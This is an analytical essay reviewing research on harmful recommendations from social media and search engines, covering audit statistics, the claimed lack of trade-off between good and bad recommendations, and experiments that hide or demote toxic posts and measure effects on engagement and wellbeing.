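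The assessments also focus mostly on risky content and user behavior, while the internal documents discuss risks from the product itself, such as autoplay, notifications and the recommender. Prevalence figures and most audits are based on judgments of individual items, so they can't show whether these features keep people watching too long.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I* found similar gaps between what Meta and TikTok claimed in public and what their internal documents showed.

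### The comparison with food

Hilbert and colleagues compare recommenders to food, because about 7% to 12% of food samples are defective in some way and public agencies monitor them. They propose a similar agency to audit algorithms regularly.

The proposal may be sensible, but the numbers don't support it very well. The 7% figure is the median defect level that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for things like mold and insects, and the agency says that defects at these levels present no health hazard. That figure is a limit, whereas 8% to 10% is an average of what auditors found, and it is probably high because many of them were looking for problems.

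Salmonella is a closer comparison because it is a real danger. US inspectors allow up to 7.5% of chicken carcass or ground beef samples to test positive, and about 0.4% of Americans catch salmonella each year. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many people bad recommendations harm, so similar rates of risk don't imply similar rates of harm.

### Who sees the bad recommendations

An average shows little about how exposure is distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 1,000 videos, and 0.2% of all views, or 2,000, are of harmful content. If these views are spread evenly, each person sees two harmful videos. If ten people account for half of them, they see 100 each and everyone else sees about one.

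The effect of the seed suggests that exposure is uneven, since people who watch different things receive different recommendations. In one of the 33 studies, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded what YouTube recommended to volunteers in their own browsers. They concluded that resentful users reach extremist videos partly through their subscriptions and links from other sites. Changing only the recommender might therefore help those users less than an audit of recommendations would suggest.

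Auditors can also simulate a user with particular interests and see what the system recommends. For a 2022 audit in the review, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened new TikTok accounts, recorded eight half-hour sessions and viewed 3,848 videos. Its researchers quickly skipped most videos, but watched those about body image, mental health, self-harm or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked them.

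*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) automated this approach. Its software opens TikTok on an Android phone and converts each video's description and speech to text. It then gives the video two scores from 0 to 1, one for how closely it matches a chosen topic and one for how negative its tone is. The software then likes, watches or skips the video and moves on to the next.

It learns which actions work through a reward that depends on how close the next video is to a target:

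Reward = 1 − (distance from the target) / √2

If the target is a fully on-topic, fully negative video, it scores 1 for both topic and tone. A video that scores 1 for topic and 0.5 for tone is 0.5 away from the target, so its reward is about 0.65. A cheerful cat video scores 0 on both, so its reward is 0.

In one experiment, an account run by software got TikTok to show it twice as much negative content about mental health as a control account saw. This shows that the feed responds to a user who keeps engaging with such videos, but not how many users do so. "Twice as much" could also mean 2% of the feed instead of 1%, or 40% instead of 20%.

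The audit also shows how hard it is to label good and bad content automatically. Le and colleagues give each topic a positive and a negative side, such as recovering from an eating disorder and promoting one. But one video in their example of negative content shows someone describing how hard it is to recover without support from family and friends. The video is sad, but a person in the same position might find it helpful. A platform that measured harm by negative tone would demote it along with the videos that encourage purging.

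### Whether good and bad rates move together

Hilbert and colleagues report no correlation between the rates of good and bad recommendations in the 50 audits that recorded both. If useful recommendations always came with harmful ones, audits with high good rates should also have high bad rates.

The researchers infer that higher utility does not inherently mean greater risk, and that designers could probably reduce harmful recommendations without losing useful ones. To support this, they also cite search engines that returned many good results and few bad ones, although the audits of those search engines covered different topics.

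Hilbert and colleagues also give an example of developers reducing risk in a different kind of system. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for the older GPT-3.5. Hilbert and colleagues credit the months OpenAI spent adjusting the model before releasing it. But they add that, according to some studies, such adjustments may have made models less accurate, which would mean that reducing risk also reduced utility.

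## What the missing correlation can and cannot show

Hilbert and colleagues cautiously conclude from the missing correlation between good and bad recommendations that there "might not be any inherent hindrance" to a design that reduces the bad and keeps the good. But they are using a pattern across many systems to predict what would happen if one of them were changed, and the pattern itself is uncertain.

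### Fifty audits from fourteen studies

The paper shows a scatter plot of the 50 audits but reports no correlation coefficient. If the coefficient were exactly zero and the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to +0.28.

The plot can't rule out a correlation of 0.28, which would be large enough to matter. Rates of good recommendations had a standard deviation of 20.7 percentage points in these audits, and rates of bad ones had a standard deviation of 13.2 points across all 151. At that correlation, an audit with 10 more points of good recommendations would have, on average, 1.8 more points of bad ones.

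The audits aren't independent either. Hilbert and colleagues' coding notes define a "good" label for only 14 of the 33 studies, and some researchers worked on two or three of those, so the 50 data points come from about ten research teams. Audits from the same study share a set of labels and often a platform, so they tend to be similar. In the extreme case, if each study counted as only one observation, the interval would widen to about ±0.53, and its upper end would mean 3.4 more points of bad recommendations for every 10 of good. The right interval is somewhere between this one and the one that treats all 50 data points as independent. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would require about 385 independent audits.

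One unusual audit can also change the correlation. If 49 audits show no correlation, adding one with 72% bad recommendations (the rate for Yandex) and, say, 5% good ones lowers it to about −0.09. According to the paper, the underlying data are public, so another researcher could calculate the correlation with and without such audits.

### Shares of the same list

Good, bad and neutral recommendations add up to 100%, so if 60% of a system's recommendations are good, at most 40% can be bad. This pushes the correlation between the good and bad rates below zero even when nothing else connects them.

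The size of the push depends on how the shares vary. Under the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for shares of a whole, the correlation is

−√[g × b / ((1 − g) × (1 − b))]

where *g* and *b* are the average shares of good and bad recommendations. With averages of 24% and 10%, this is −√[(0.24 × 0.10)/(0.76 × 0.90)], or about −0.19.

So if good and bad recommendations were connected only by competing for the same places, we should expect a correlation of −0.19. A correlation of zero is higher, so the two may rise together slightly, but with so few audits this is only weak evidence. The model is simple, but it fits the review's numbers tolerably well. Given how much the good rates vary, it predicts a standard deviation of 14.5 points for the bad rates, close to the 13.2 across all the audits.

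An easy way to avoid this problem is to measure bad recommendations as a share of those that aren't good. An audit with 20% good and 10% bad recommendations then has a bad share of 12.5% (10 out of 80), and one with 60% good and 10% bad has a share of 25% (10 out of 40). In the Dirichlet model, this share is unrelated to the rate of good recommendations, so a correlation of zero would really mean no connection.

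### Seeds and topics

Good seeds tend to raise good recommendations and lower bad ones, so pooling audits with good and bad seeds creates a negative correlation between good and bad recommendations. This correlation comes from the researchers' choice of seeds, not from how the systems work, and it could cancel out a positive correlation among audits that start from the same kind of seed.

The effect could be large. Suppose half of the audits have good seeds and half have bad ones, with the averages and standard deviations that the review reports for each group. If good and bad rates were unrelated within each group, the correlation across both groups would be about −0.28. For the overall correlation to be zero, the correlation within the groups would have to be about +0.4. These estimates use figures for bad recommendations that exclude the four audits of children's channels, but the review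 reports figures for good recommendations only with those audits included.

The plot did include the four audits, and if the figures for bad recommendations include them too, the same calculation gives a hidden correlation of only 0.04. However, those audits had high rates of both good and bad recommendations. Two had 60% good recommendations, and the four averaged about 35% bad ones. They may have added a positive correlation that offset the negative one from the seeds, in which case the lack of correlation depends on one study of what YouTube plays after children's videos.

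The share of good results in an audit also depends on its topic. When researchers searched Google for information about flu vaccines in a 2012 study, it had plenty of official pages to choose from, and 89% of the results were good. On other topics, few pages would count as good. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, searched for "9/11" on five search engines and found no pages debunking conspiracy theories about the attacks. Accurate pages described what happened without mentioning the theories, so the review would count them as neutral, and a search engine that returned only such pages would have a good rate of zero.

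Hilbert and colleagues support their inference by contrasting search engines that returned about 25% bad and 3% good results with others that returned over 50% good and 2% bad. The first figures come from searches for a Russian opposition campaign, and the second from studies of vaccines and conspiracy theories. Redesigning a search engine cannot turn one set of results into the other, because the people in these studies were searching for different things.

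### What auditors don't count

Even if good recommendations were completely unrelated to bad ones, the effect on users would remain unclear, because auditors label most of what people enjoy as neutral. In this invented example, a video platform starts filtering more strictly:

| Out of 100 recommendations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 4 |
| Good | 20 | 20 |
| Neutral, and the viewer enjoys it | 50 | 30 |
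| Neutral, and the viewer ignores it | 20 | 46 |

An auditor would report that the platform had cut bad recommendations by more than half without losing any good ones, even though the viewer had lost 20 videos they would have enjoyed.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a platform replaced some debunking videos with excellent cooking videos, its good rate would fall even though its users might be better off.

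### Differences between systems and changes within one

Suppose none of these problems existed, and researchers had perfect measurements of three systems. Their rates of good and bad recommendations have a correlation of exactly zero:

| System | Good | Bad | Good, after a change | Bad, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Q | 30% | 6% | 40% | 8% |
| R | 40% | 10% | 50% | 12% |

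The last two columns show the results after each company adjusts its ranking to show more good items. All three gain 10 points of good recommendations and 2 points of bad ones. Every company faces a trade-off, but the correlation across the systems is zero before and after the change.

This can happen because systems differ in many ways besides their ranking weights. Q may have better classifiers than P, or less spam among its candidates. An audit records only one point for each system, but the trade-off a system's engineers face depends on the frontier of points that system could reach. Auditing a hundred more systems like these would make the estimated correlation of zero more precise without revealing that trade-off.

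A strong correlation across systems would be no more informative. Three systems with good rates of 10%, 20% and 30% and bad rates of 2%, 6% and 10% have a perfect positive correlation. The correlation might exist only because the third system covers a topic that attracts both conspiracy theorists and people who argue with them. Each company might still be able to filter out its bad recommendations without losing good ones.

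However, the table with P, Q and R also offers a better argument for Hilbert and colleagues' conclusion. Q makes more good recommendations than P and fewer bad ones. If the two systems serve the same people and choose from the same items, P's engineers could improve on both counts by copying Q, even though they face a trade-off when they only adjust their own weights.

Hilbert and colleagues borrow a standard of this kind from a legal scholar's work on product liability, in which the issue is whether "alternative designs exist that offer equivalent utility and less risk". One such design is enough to settle the issue, provided that the comparison is fair, so a correlation isn't required.

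### The same searches on different engines

The fairest comparisons in the review come from search engines, because researchers can type the same words into each one on the same day. Urman and colleagues did this in March and May 2021 with Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. Their software opened a browser, entered a search, scrolled down the first page and recorded the results. They used servers in California, Ohio and London, and at each location ran 12 copies of the software per search engine in March and 6 in May to reduce the effect of random variation in the results.

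Three of the six searches ("flat earth", "new world order" and "qanon") name particular conspiracy theories, and the other three ("9/11", "illuminati" and "george soros") are subjects that attract them. Two coders read the 375 different pages that appeared and decided whether each one promoted a conspiracy theory, debunked one, mentioned one without taking sides or didn't mention one.

Location and date made little difference, but the search engine made a large one. The table shows the share of results that promoted a theory, leaving out Yandex, which had the most.

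| Search | Google | Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth, illuminati | None | 25–50% |
| QAnon | None | Up to 25% |
| George Soros | None | Under 30% |
| New world order | None, except a few in the US in May | Under 20% |
| 9/11 | None | Low, but at times close to 50% on Yahoo |

Google returned far fewer bad results than the other search engines, and for most searches its share of debunking pages was similar to theirs. Input's *Which search engine serves up the most conspiracy theories?* puts Google's share at about one in four, so the review's figure of over 50% good results probably comes from the vaccine study. Google also had the most links to scientific sources and the most pages that didn't mention conspiracy theories at all.

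This is much better evidence than the scatter plot, since the searches, dates and labels were the same for every engine. It shows that a search engine can almost eliminate pages that promote conspiracy theories while keeping pages that debunk them. Urman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and urge the other companies to follow Google's example.

It's less clear how easily they could do so, since Google may have better data or more staff working on the problem. Urman and colleagues attribute the difference to Google's efforts to reduce misinformation, but one of them, Roberto Ulloa, told Input that the team wasn't sure whether the results were intentional or a side effect of how Google trains and tunes its system. Google might also face a trade-off if it tried to go further.

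The comparison included fewer than five independent systems, because Yahoo and DuckDuckGo get some of their results from Bing. The figures for Yandex are incomplete because Yandex's bot defenses blocked many of the automated searches. All the searches were in English, and none came from a user with a search history.

Returning debunking pages isn't the same as being useful, either. Someone who types "flat earth" into a search engine may want the Flat Earth Society's website, perhaps to write an article about the group, and Google didn't link to sites like that. Many people who replied to a tweet about the study said they would give up Google because of its "censorship". Google's results may well have been less useful to these users, although most people might prefer them.

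A comparison of Google and Yandex in Russia shows how much depends on the labels. For *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022) searched both engines for "Smart Voting" from September 10 to 20, 2021, around the Russian parliamentary election. Smart Voting was a project in which the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and his associates told people which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. A Russian court had ordered both companies to stop showing results for the phrase.

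Neither company fully complied. Using software that appeared to be in Saint Petersburg, the researchers collected 731 links, 119 of them distinct. About half of the results on each engine were neutral. Almost all the rest on Google supported Smart Voting, and many linked to the project's own websites. Yandex returned a link to the main site only once, and it always returned more pages against the project than for it. It also gave more prominence to conspiracy theories, such as a claim that the Pentagon was behind the project.

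On September 11, 34% of Google's results supported Smart Voting and 3% criticized it. An auditor who thinks voters should be able to find out about the opposition would record 34% good and 3% bad. A Russian official would swap the two numbers. Of the same results, 16% promoted a conspiracy theory and none debunked one, so an auditor looking at conspiracy theories would record 0% good and 16% bad.

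Makhortykh and colleagues think Yandex's results reflect government pressure. When Yandex removed the opposition's links, it reduced harm by the court's standard, but by the voters' standard it removed some of the most useful results and left the harmful ones. The comparison between the two engines is fair in that both received the same search, but we learn more from it about politics than about how much utility an engineer has to give up to reduce harm.

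### Asking users instead of auditors

Surveys avoid having auditors decide what is good for other people. The University of Southern California's Neely Center runs the Neely Social Media Index, a repeated survey of a nationally representative panel of American adults. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) explains that technology companies previously used the questions internally, and that asking them separately for each platform allows platforms to be compared.

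Respondents answer four questions about each service they use. They say whether, in the past 28 days, they:

- experienced something that affected them negatively
- saw content they consider bad for the world
- learned something useful or important
- had a meaningful connection with other people

Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* reports on six waves of the survey, from March 2023 to January 2025, covering 16 services. In the last wave, X had the highest share of users who saw content they considered bad for the world, at 33%, followed by Facebook at 25%. YouTube had the highest share who learned something, at 50.9%, but was statistically tied with Reddit. *Designing Tomorrow*, the newsletter that publishes the index, reports similar results from a survey in Poland, where negative experiences were most common on X and Facebook,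 and learning was most common on YouTube.

The rates of good and bad experiences have no simple relationship across these services. Pinterest had one of the lowest rates of content that was bad for the world and one of the highest rates of learning. Online games and Snapchat also had low rates of bad content, but they had the lowest rates of learning, at 5% and 3.5%, in the first results published by USC Neely Center (2023). Reddit users learned a lot, yet Motyl lists Reddit among the traditional social media platforms that tend to produce more bad experiences than messaging services.

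This fits Hilbert and colleagues' cautious claim that more utility doesn't have to mean more risk, but the fit depends on which benefit we choose. Pinterest does well on learning and badly on connection. In the first wave, only 4.1% of respondents reported a meaningful connection with others on Pinterest, compared with 47.5% for text messages. People use Pinterest to save pictures, so they have few opportunities to insult one another or make friends.

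The 16 services also include text messaging, email and video calls, which don't need a recommender and mostly connect people who already know each other. We would learn little about how to design a feed from a correlation that includes them.

Another difficulty is that heavier users have more chances to see both good and bad things. Suppose one in every thousand items on each of two platforms is bad enough for a user to remember. About 10% of people who see 100 items a month will report a bad experience, compared with about 63% of those who see 1,000. The same is true of useful items, so heavy use increases both good and bad experiences, even if the two feeds are equally good. The audits have the opposite problem because their shares have to add up to 100%.

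Changes within a platform are more informative because more factors stay constant. The table shows these changes between March 2023 and January 2025, in percentage points.

| Platform | Learned something useful | Saw content bad for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | +19.6 | −2.6 |
| X | +9.1 | Slight rise |
| Nextdoor | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Pinterest | +6.9 | No significant change |

Nextdoor's increase in learning was just inside the margin of error, and so were all the changes in the last column.

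Reddit is the most encouraging case. Far more of its users said they learned something, and there was no sign that more of them saw harmful content. If Reddit had improved its recommender during these two years, this might look like a gain in utility without an increase in harm.

But Reddit's users changed as well. The share of American adults who used it grew by 39.6% over the period, and Motyl suggests that a deal with Google may have helped, perhaps by bringing more people from Google's search results. People who arrive with a specific question are likely to learn something and unlikely to stay for an argument. X lost more than a quarter of its American users, and those who disliked it most may have been the first to leave. Motyl also points out that the last wave covered the 2024 US election, when more people would have gone to X for political news. All of these changes can be explained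 without a different ranking algorithm.

### A study that could settle it

The best test would be an experiment on one platform. Its engineers would randomly assign users to several versions of the ranking system that differ only in how heavily they penalize harmful items, from no penalty to a severe one. Everyone's feed would draw on the same kinds of candidates, so differences in topics and seeds would average out.

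Researchers would then measure what each group saw and how its members felt about it. Auditors could label a random sample of the recommendations without knowing which group they came from. Users could answer questions like those in the Neely index, and the company could track how many were still using the platform months later. Plotting harm against utility for each group would show the trade-off directly. If the first few versions reduced harm while utility stayed level, the company could make those changes without leaving users worse off. The trade-off would start where utility began to fall.

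Parts of this already exist. Cunningham and colleagues describe TRIPS, a survey in which Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram compared users who had received recent product changes with a group who hadn't. The changes had not reduced how many people reported bullying, but those who did report it described it as less severe. Counting only bad recommendations would have missed that improvement.

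*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment by outside researchers, asked people similar questions about their previous two weeks on Facebook, X and Reddit, including whether they had seen content that was bad for the world and whether they had experienced a meaningful connection.

The experiment would need to be large, because a small one could easily miss a real drop in utility. Suppose half of the users normally say they learned something useful in the past month, and the company wants to rule out a fall of 2 percentage points. It would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so, assuming the true effect is zero. Ruling out a fall of 5 points would take about 1,570 per group. A large platform could recruit either number in a day, but academics who pay each participant might struggle with the larger one.

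Outsiders can run a less demanding version of the ideal experiment by keeping the items fixed and changing only their order. In one study in Hilbert and colleagues' review, researchers searched Amazon for vaccine-related products on 15 consecutive days and sorted the results in five ways, including by price, customer rating and Amazon's own "featured" order. The review includes only two audits of Amazon, so its averages don't show how the five rankings compared.

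Researchers could also repeat an audit after a company changes its system. Microsoft told Input that it had reviewed the findings about Bing and taken action. Running the same six searches again would show whether Bing now promotes fewer conspiracy theories and whether it still returns as many pages that debunk them. Because the web has changed since 2021, they would also have to repeat the searches on the other engines to separate the effect of Microsoft's changes from the effects of other changes.

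## Experiments that remove or demote harmful content

In a simpler version of this experiment, researchers and at least one platform removed harmful posts from real feeds, or moved them further down, and checked whether people used the platform less.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues released the first version of their toxicity experiment in December 2022 and have revised it several times since. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, who installed a desktop browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants.

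A classifier scored each post or comment from 0 to 1, estimating the share of human raters who would call it toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion). The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually in less than half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap.

This removed about 7% of the content the platforms sent, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. The table shows how people's use of the platforms changed, according to the January 2025 version of the paper.

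| Platform | Time per day | Posts and comments | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −1.3 minutes (9%) | −23% | −27% |
| Twitter | No significant change | No significant change | −6% |
| YouTube | −0.6 minutes (7%) | No significant change | Not measured |

The counts of posts, comments and ads include those the extension hid, so a fall in these counts means people scrolled less. The fall in Twitter ads was marginally significant. An index combining time, scrolling, clicks and other activity on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect.

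Much of the lost time went to other sites. The estimates add up to about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms and 1.8 more minutes on 38 related sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The extension didn't filter those sites, and it didn't work on phones, where participants did about 40% of their Twitter and Facebook browsing. Their total exposure to toxic posts therefore fell by much less than 73%.

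Cunningham had several doubts about an early version of the study. It reported a 20% fall in Facebook consumption, which would mean that for each item hidden, users stopped viewing more than two others. The effects also looked very weak when plotted over time, and Cunningham found it hard to follow the argument that differences in who dropped out hadn't caused the results.

The 2025 version addresses the last two points better than the first. The effect on the engagement index was stable from week to week. About 91% of the treated group and 87.5% of the control group stayed until the end, and neither heavy use nor a toxic feed predicted who would leave.

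But the effect on Facebook is still surprisingly large. The extension hid about 3.6 items per person per day, and people scrolled through 16.5 fewer, or more than four for each item hidden. Most of the decline was in the main feed and less than a third was in comments, so toxic posts drawing people into long comment arguments is probably not the main explanation.

The results are also less certain than they first appear. One person's behavior is similar from day to day, so 56 days of data from one user provide much less information than data from 56 users. When the researchers corrected for this more strictly, the fall in the overall index was significant only at the 10% level, although the fall on Facebook was still significant at the usual 5% level. The participants were also heavy desktop users, and Democrats were overrepresented.

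In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

### Demoting posts instead of hiding them

A platform can also leave a harmful post in the feed but rank it lower. Facebook tested a weaker and a stronger demotion in 2020, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article based partly on an internal summary of the results.

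Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second version, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

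This is roughly what Cunningham's model of the frontier predicts for a small penalty. The article gives no sample size, duration or effect sizes, so we can't tell how much extra harm Facebook accepted to keep those visits. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

The label is also ambiguous. Someone might call an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world" because the massacre was bad, and a model trained on such answers could demote important news.

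In another trial on Facebook, users saw less harmful content but spent no less time on the platform. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* describes how researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 volunteers around the 2020 US election. The volunteers also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from known sources of misinformation. But the researchers weren't trying to remove either, so the trial doesn't show how a stronger, targeted reduction would affect time spent.

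### Partisan hostility on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X's "For You" feed without the company's help. A large language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working across party lines. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed.

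In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants had hostile posts moved far down for a week. In a parallel experiment, others had extra hostile posts added at random positions in their feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Outcome | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
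|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

A two-point shift is about as large as three years' growth in affective polarization in the US, according to the preprint. But the 95% confidence interval for the demotion group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The changes in anger and sadness had faded by the final survey, which participants took the day after the experiment ended. No later survey tested whether the extra warmth lasted.

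The version published in *Science* in November 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also reports shifts of about two points, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Piccardi and colleagues report in their preprint that demoting hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They acknowledge that a larger study might detect an effect but expect it to be small.

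It is unclear whether demoting hostile posts would reduce engagement only slightly. In an experiment on X, participants liked 4.15% of the posts they saw when hostile ones were demoted, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46% compared with 0.74%. These are relative falls of 16% and 38%, but the study was too small to show whether they were due to chance. The researchers had also told participants to use X every day, which would have hidden any tendency to visit less often.

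### Finding the harmful posts

Both extensions relied on software to recognize harmful posts. Conventional classifiers need many labeled examples, so they can miss a new kind of harm, such as a dangerous challenge newly popular among teenagers. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could recognize harmful posts with few or no examples.

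One method has a model compare two items at a time and pick the more harmful one. The chosen item gets a point, and if both are harmless, neither does. After comparing every pair, the system sorts the items from fewest points to most. Harmless items tie at zero, so the method needs another rule to order them.

The researchers tested the method on simulated feeds of 20 items, most of them built from descriptions of YouTube videos that people had already labeled. When half of the items were harmful, the method raised the share of harmless items in the first five places to 86.1%, compared with 78.7% for OpenAI's moderation tool. When a tenth were harmful, the shares were 90.5% and 83%.

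The second comparison is less impressive than it looks. If two of 20 items are harmful, a random order fills 90% of the first five places with harmless items on average. Oak and colleagues report a starting figure of 70.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their description of randomly sampled feeds.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 380 comparisons for 20 items and almost 250,000 for the 500 candidates that a platform might rank, so a company could probably use the method only on the final few dozen. The test shows that better detection may be possible, but it involved no real users and so didn't measure engagement or satisfaction.

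### When the recommender learns from the change

A browser extension changes what a person sees without notifying the platform. In the toxicity experiment, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube kept sending equally toxic content to both groups, so their recommenders had apparently not adjusted to the intervention. However, when a platform changes its own ranking, it also changes the data its recommender learns from.

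*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can defeat a campaign's purpose. One of China's largest short-video platforms wanted to discourage late-night use, so it asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users. The researchers compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others.

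Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues explain the result as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any.
2. Because these users saw so few, they had little chance to show their interest, and the recommender had no reason to change its estimate.
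3. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the score of each sleep reminder. This lifted some reminders into the feed in place of other videos. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared.
4. Some users responded well to the reminders, which gave the recommender new evidence about their tastes.
5. The recommender updated its estimates and began to show these users more celebrity entertainment, even without the bonus.
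6. The new feed suited them better, so they stayed longer.

Suppose a video needs a score of 0.60 to enter someone's feed, and celebrity videos score 0.55 (these numbers are invented). A bonus of 0.10 lets one celebrity video in as a reminder. If the user watches it to the end, the recommender might raise the score of similar videos to 0.65, and they would no longer need a bonus.

The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use. But the evidence for the explanation is indirect, because the researchers used changes in what the recommender showed and what people watched to infer what it had learned. The lasting effect counts against a simpler explanation, that people just enjoyed the novelty of the reminders.

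The size of the effect is also puzzling. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The paper's main method averages over everyone in each group, so the additional 16% of treated users who received a reminder would have to account for the whole increase. Their use would have had to rise by about 13% of the average user's total after a single promoted video that generally lasted less than 30 seconds.

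Luo and colleagues see the outcome partly as an improvement, because the recommender's predictions of what people like became more accurate. But much of the extra viewing happened in the middle of the night, when the platform considered that people should be asleep. The trial measured use but not sleep or satisfaction, so it can't show whether users were better off.

If a platform demoted toxic posts, its recommender might similarly learn from how users respond to the replacements. It could find interests it had missed and win back some of the lost engagement, but it could also find a different kind of content that keeps people up too late. Browser-extension experiments do not capture either effect.

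### When demotion costs engagement

The largest loss of use occurred in an experiment that removed personalization altogether. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, some of whom received random posts instead of a ranked feed. Those users' exposure to toxic posts, mainly hateful content about minorities, fell by 27%, but they used the platform 35% less.

| Experiment | Harmful content | Use of the platform |
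|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts and comments hidden | Average toxicity −73% | Small fall, mostly on Facebook |
| "Bad for the world" posts demoted strongly | Fell | Fewer visits |
| More such posts demoted weakly | Fell by less | No fall |
| Like-minded sources cut by a third | Fell | No change in time spent |
| Hostile political posts demoted on X | −91% | No significant change |
| Random posts in India | −27% | −35% |

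The 35% loss can't be attributed to the removal of toxic posts alone, because a random feed also stops showing people the harmless posts they like. Toxic exposure may also have fallen partly because people used the platform less. Kalra found that these users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see, so their interest in such posts had not disappeared.

The other differences depend more on how engaging the harmful posts are compared with their replacements than on how much content is removed. The experiment on X demoted about a tenth of the feed with no clear loss, while the toxicity experiment hid only 7% and engagement fell. In the experiment on X, hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, so people may have lost little when other posts took their place.

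Toxic posts seem to be more engaging than the alternatives. In a separate survey of 4,120 American adults, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had some people copy out a post expressing hatred of a racial group and others copy out the same post with "Mondays" in place of the group. The hateful version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing by doing so.

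Sample size also affects which studies find a loss of utility. A platform that tests millions of users can detect a change in retention as small as Cunningham's 0.1%, but an experiment with a few hundred people can't. The finding of no significant change on X therefore doesn't rule out a small loss.

The extension studies may overstate how much a platform would lose by removing or demoting harmful content, because an extension can hide or reorder only the posts the platform has already sent, while the platform could choose the best replacement from its whole pool of candidates. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would eventually leave, or come to prefer the cleaner feed.

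### Whether users lose anything

When engagement falls, the platform loses advertising revenue, but users may not miss the harmful content. In the survey, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked people how much they would want to be paid to copy out 100 more posts. The hateful post got more clicks than the harmless version, but people who had seen it asked for $0.62 more than those who had seen the harmless one. They also rated it less entertaining, at 24 out of 100 compared with 35.

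The payment result was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions. It also doesn't apply to everything a classifier labels toxic. People rated an insult containing a swear word as more entertaining than a polite version, and didn't ask for more money to read posts like it.

Other research gives reasons to doubt that time spent measures benefit. Allcott (2019) reports that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections became happier but knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have problems with self-control.

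*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding this content worsened users' symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points.

Part of the control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and their symptoms didn't change, so the cause wasn't simply a disrupted feed. The experiment ran once during the 2024 election campaign and once outside any campaign, with similar results. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

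The most likely explanation in the data is loneliness, which increased by 0.34 standard deviations. A rude post from a friend still shows what the friend is thinking and arguing about. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people connect through topics instead of personal ties.

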